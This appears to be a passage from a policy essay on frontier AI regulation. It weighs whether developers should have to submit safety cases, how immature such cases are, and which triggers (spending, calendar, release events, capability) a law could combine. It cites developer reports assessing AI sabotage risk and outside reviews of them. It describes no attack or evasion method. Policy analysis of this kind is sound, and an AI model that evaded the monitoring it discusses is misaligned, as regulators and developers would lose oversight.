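ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* reports that all three top developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside rule prevented them. It adds that no law or current proposal would require practices adequate to the risks. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, but the changes in Anthropic's policy and the weakening of New York's law fit its account.

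Officials are also already making these decisions. If the government blocks releases on unspecified criteria, a company cannot know what evidence would satisfy it. Even an immature safety argument would give both sides specific claims to dispute. If a developer cannot make a convincing argument because the methods are too weak, that is a reason to be cautious about the model as well as the law.

The methods have improved with use. In its February report, Anthropic headed its first two claims about sabotage "Prior expectations" and "Alignment assessment", which are kinds of evidence. By August, each heading was a statement that could be true or false. METR's terms also improved. Under earlier arrangements, it had to submit some evaluation reports to the companies for approval, but the companies had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report as a whole.

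The immaturity of safety cases is therefore a strong objection to fining a company, or stopping a release, solely because an official finds its safety case unconvincing, but a much weaker objection to making the company write and submit one. A law could begin with submission and outside comment, and protect honest statements of doubt. It could add a standard for rejection once reviewers had examined enough safety cases to agree on what a bad one looks like. Until then, the authorities would have to make clear that receiving a safety case does not mean approving it, or it could create the false assurance that critics fear.

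### Which designs fit together

Most of these triggers can be combined because they settle different questions:

| Part of the rule | What it settles | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | Who owes an argument | Developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Calendar | The longest the public can wait | A full argument about all the company's models every six months |
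| Event | When an update must come sooner | Before a release or large-scale internal use, and promptly after a serious incident |
| Capability | How deep the argument must go | A short inability argument for weak models, a full safety case for strong ones |

Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to provide an argument about Model 2 before its staff used the model widely. That argument could have built on an earlier one. METR noted in its review of the 2025 pilot that Anthropic claimed its reasoning also applied to future models within a stated scope. A developer could check a new model against the scope of its last periodic argument and write a short update if the model fell within it. Model 2's higher score at substituting for researchers would have been a reason to look closely at whether it fell within that scope.

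Requiring an argument for every developer's models fits less well with a company trigger, which is meant to exempt most developers. A law could require graded arguments only for covered companies' models, including all of them, but it would then need a separate rule for a small developer with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a hybrid that would cover any company that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations or at least $100 million in compute. A cheap distilled model could escape that trigger too, so the law would still need a power to designate individual models based on their capabilities, like the European Commission's.
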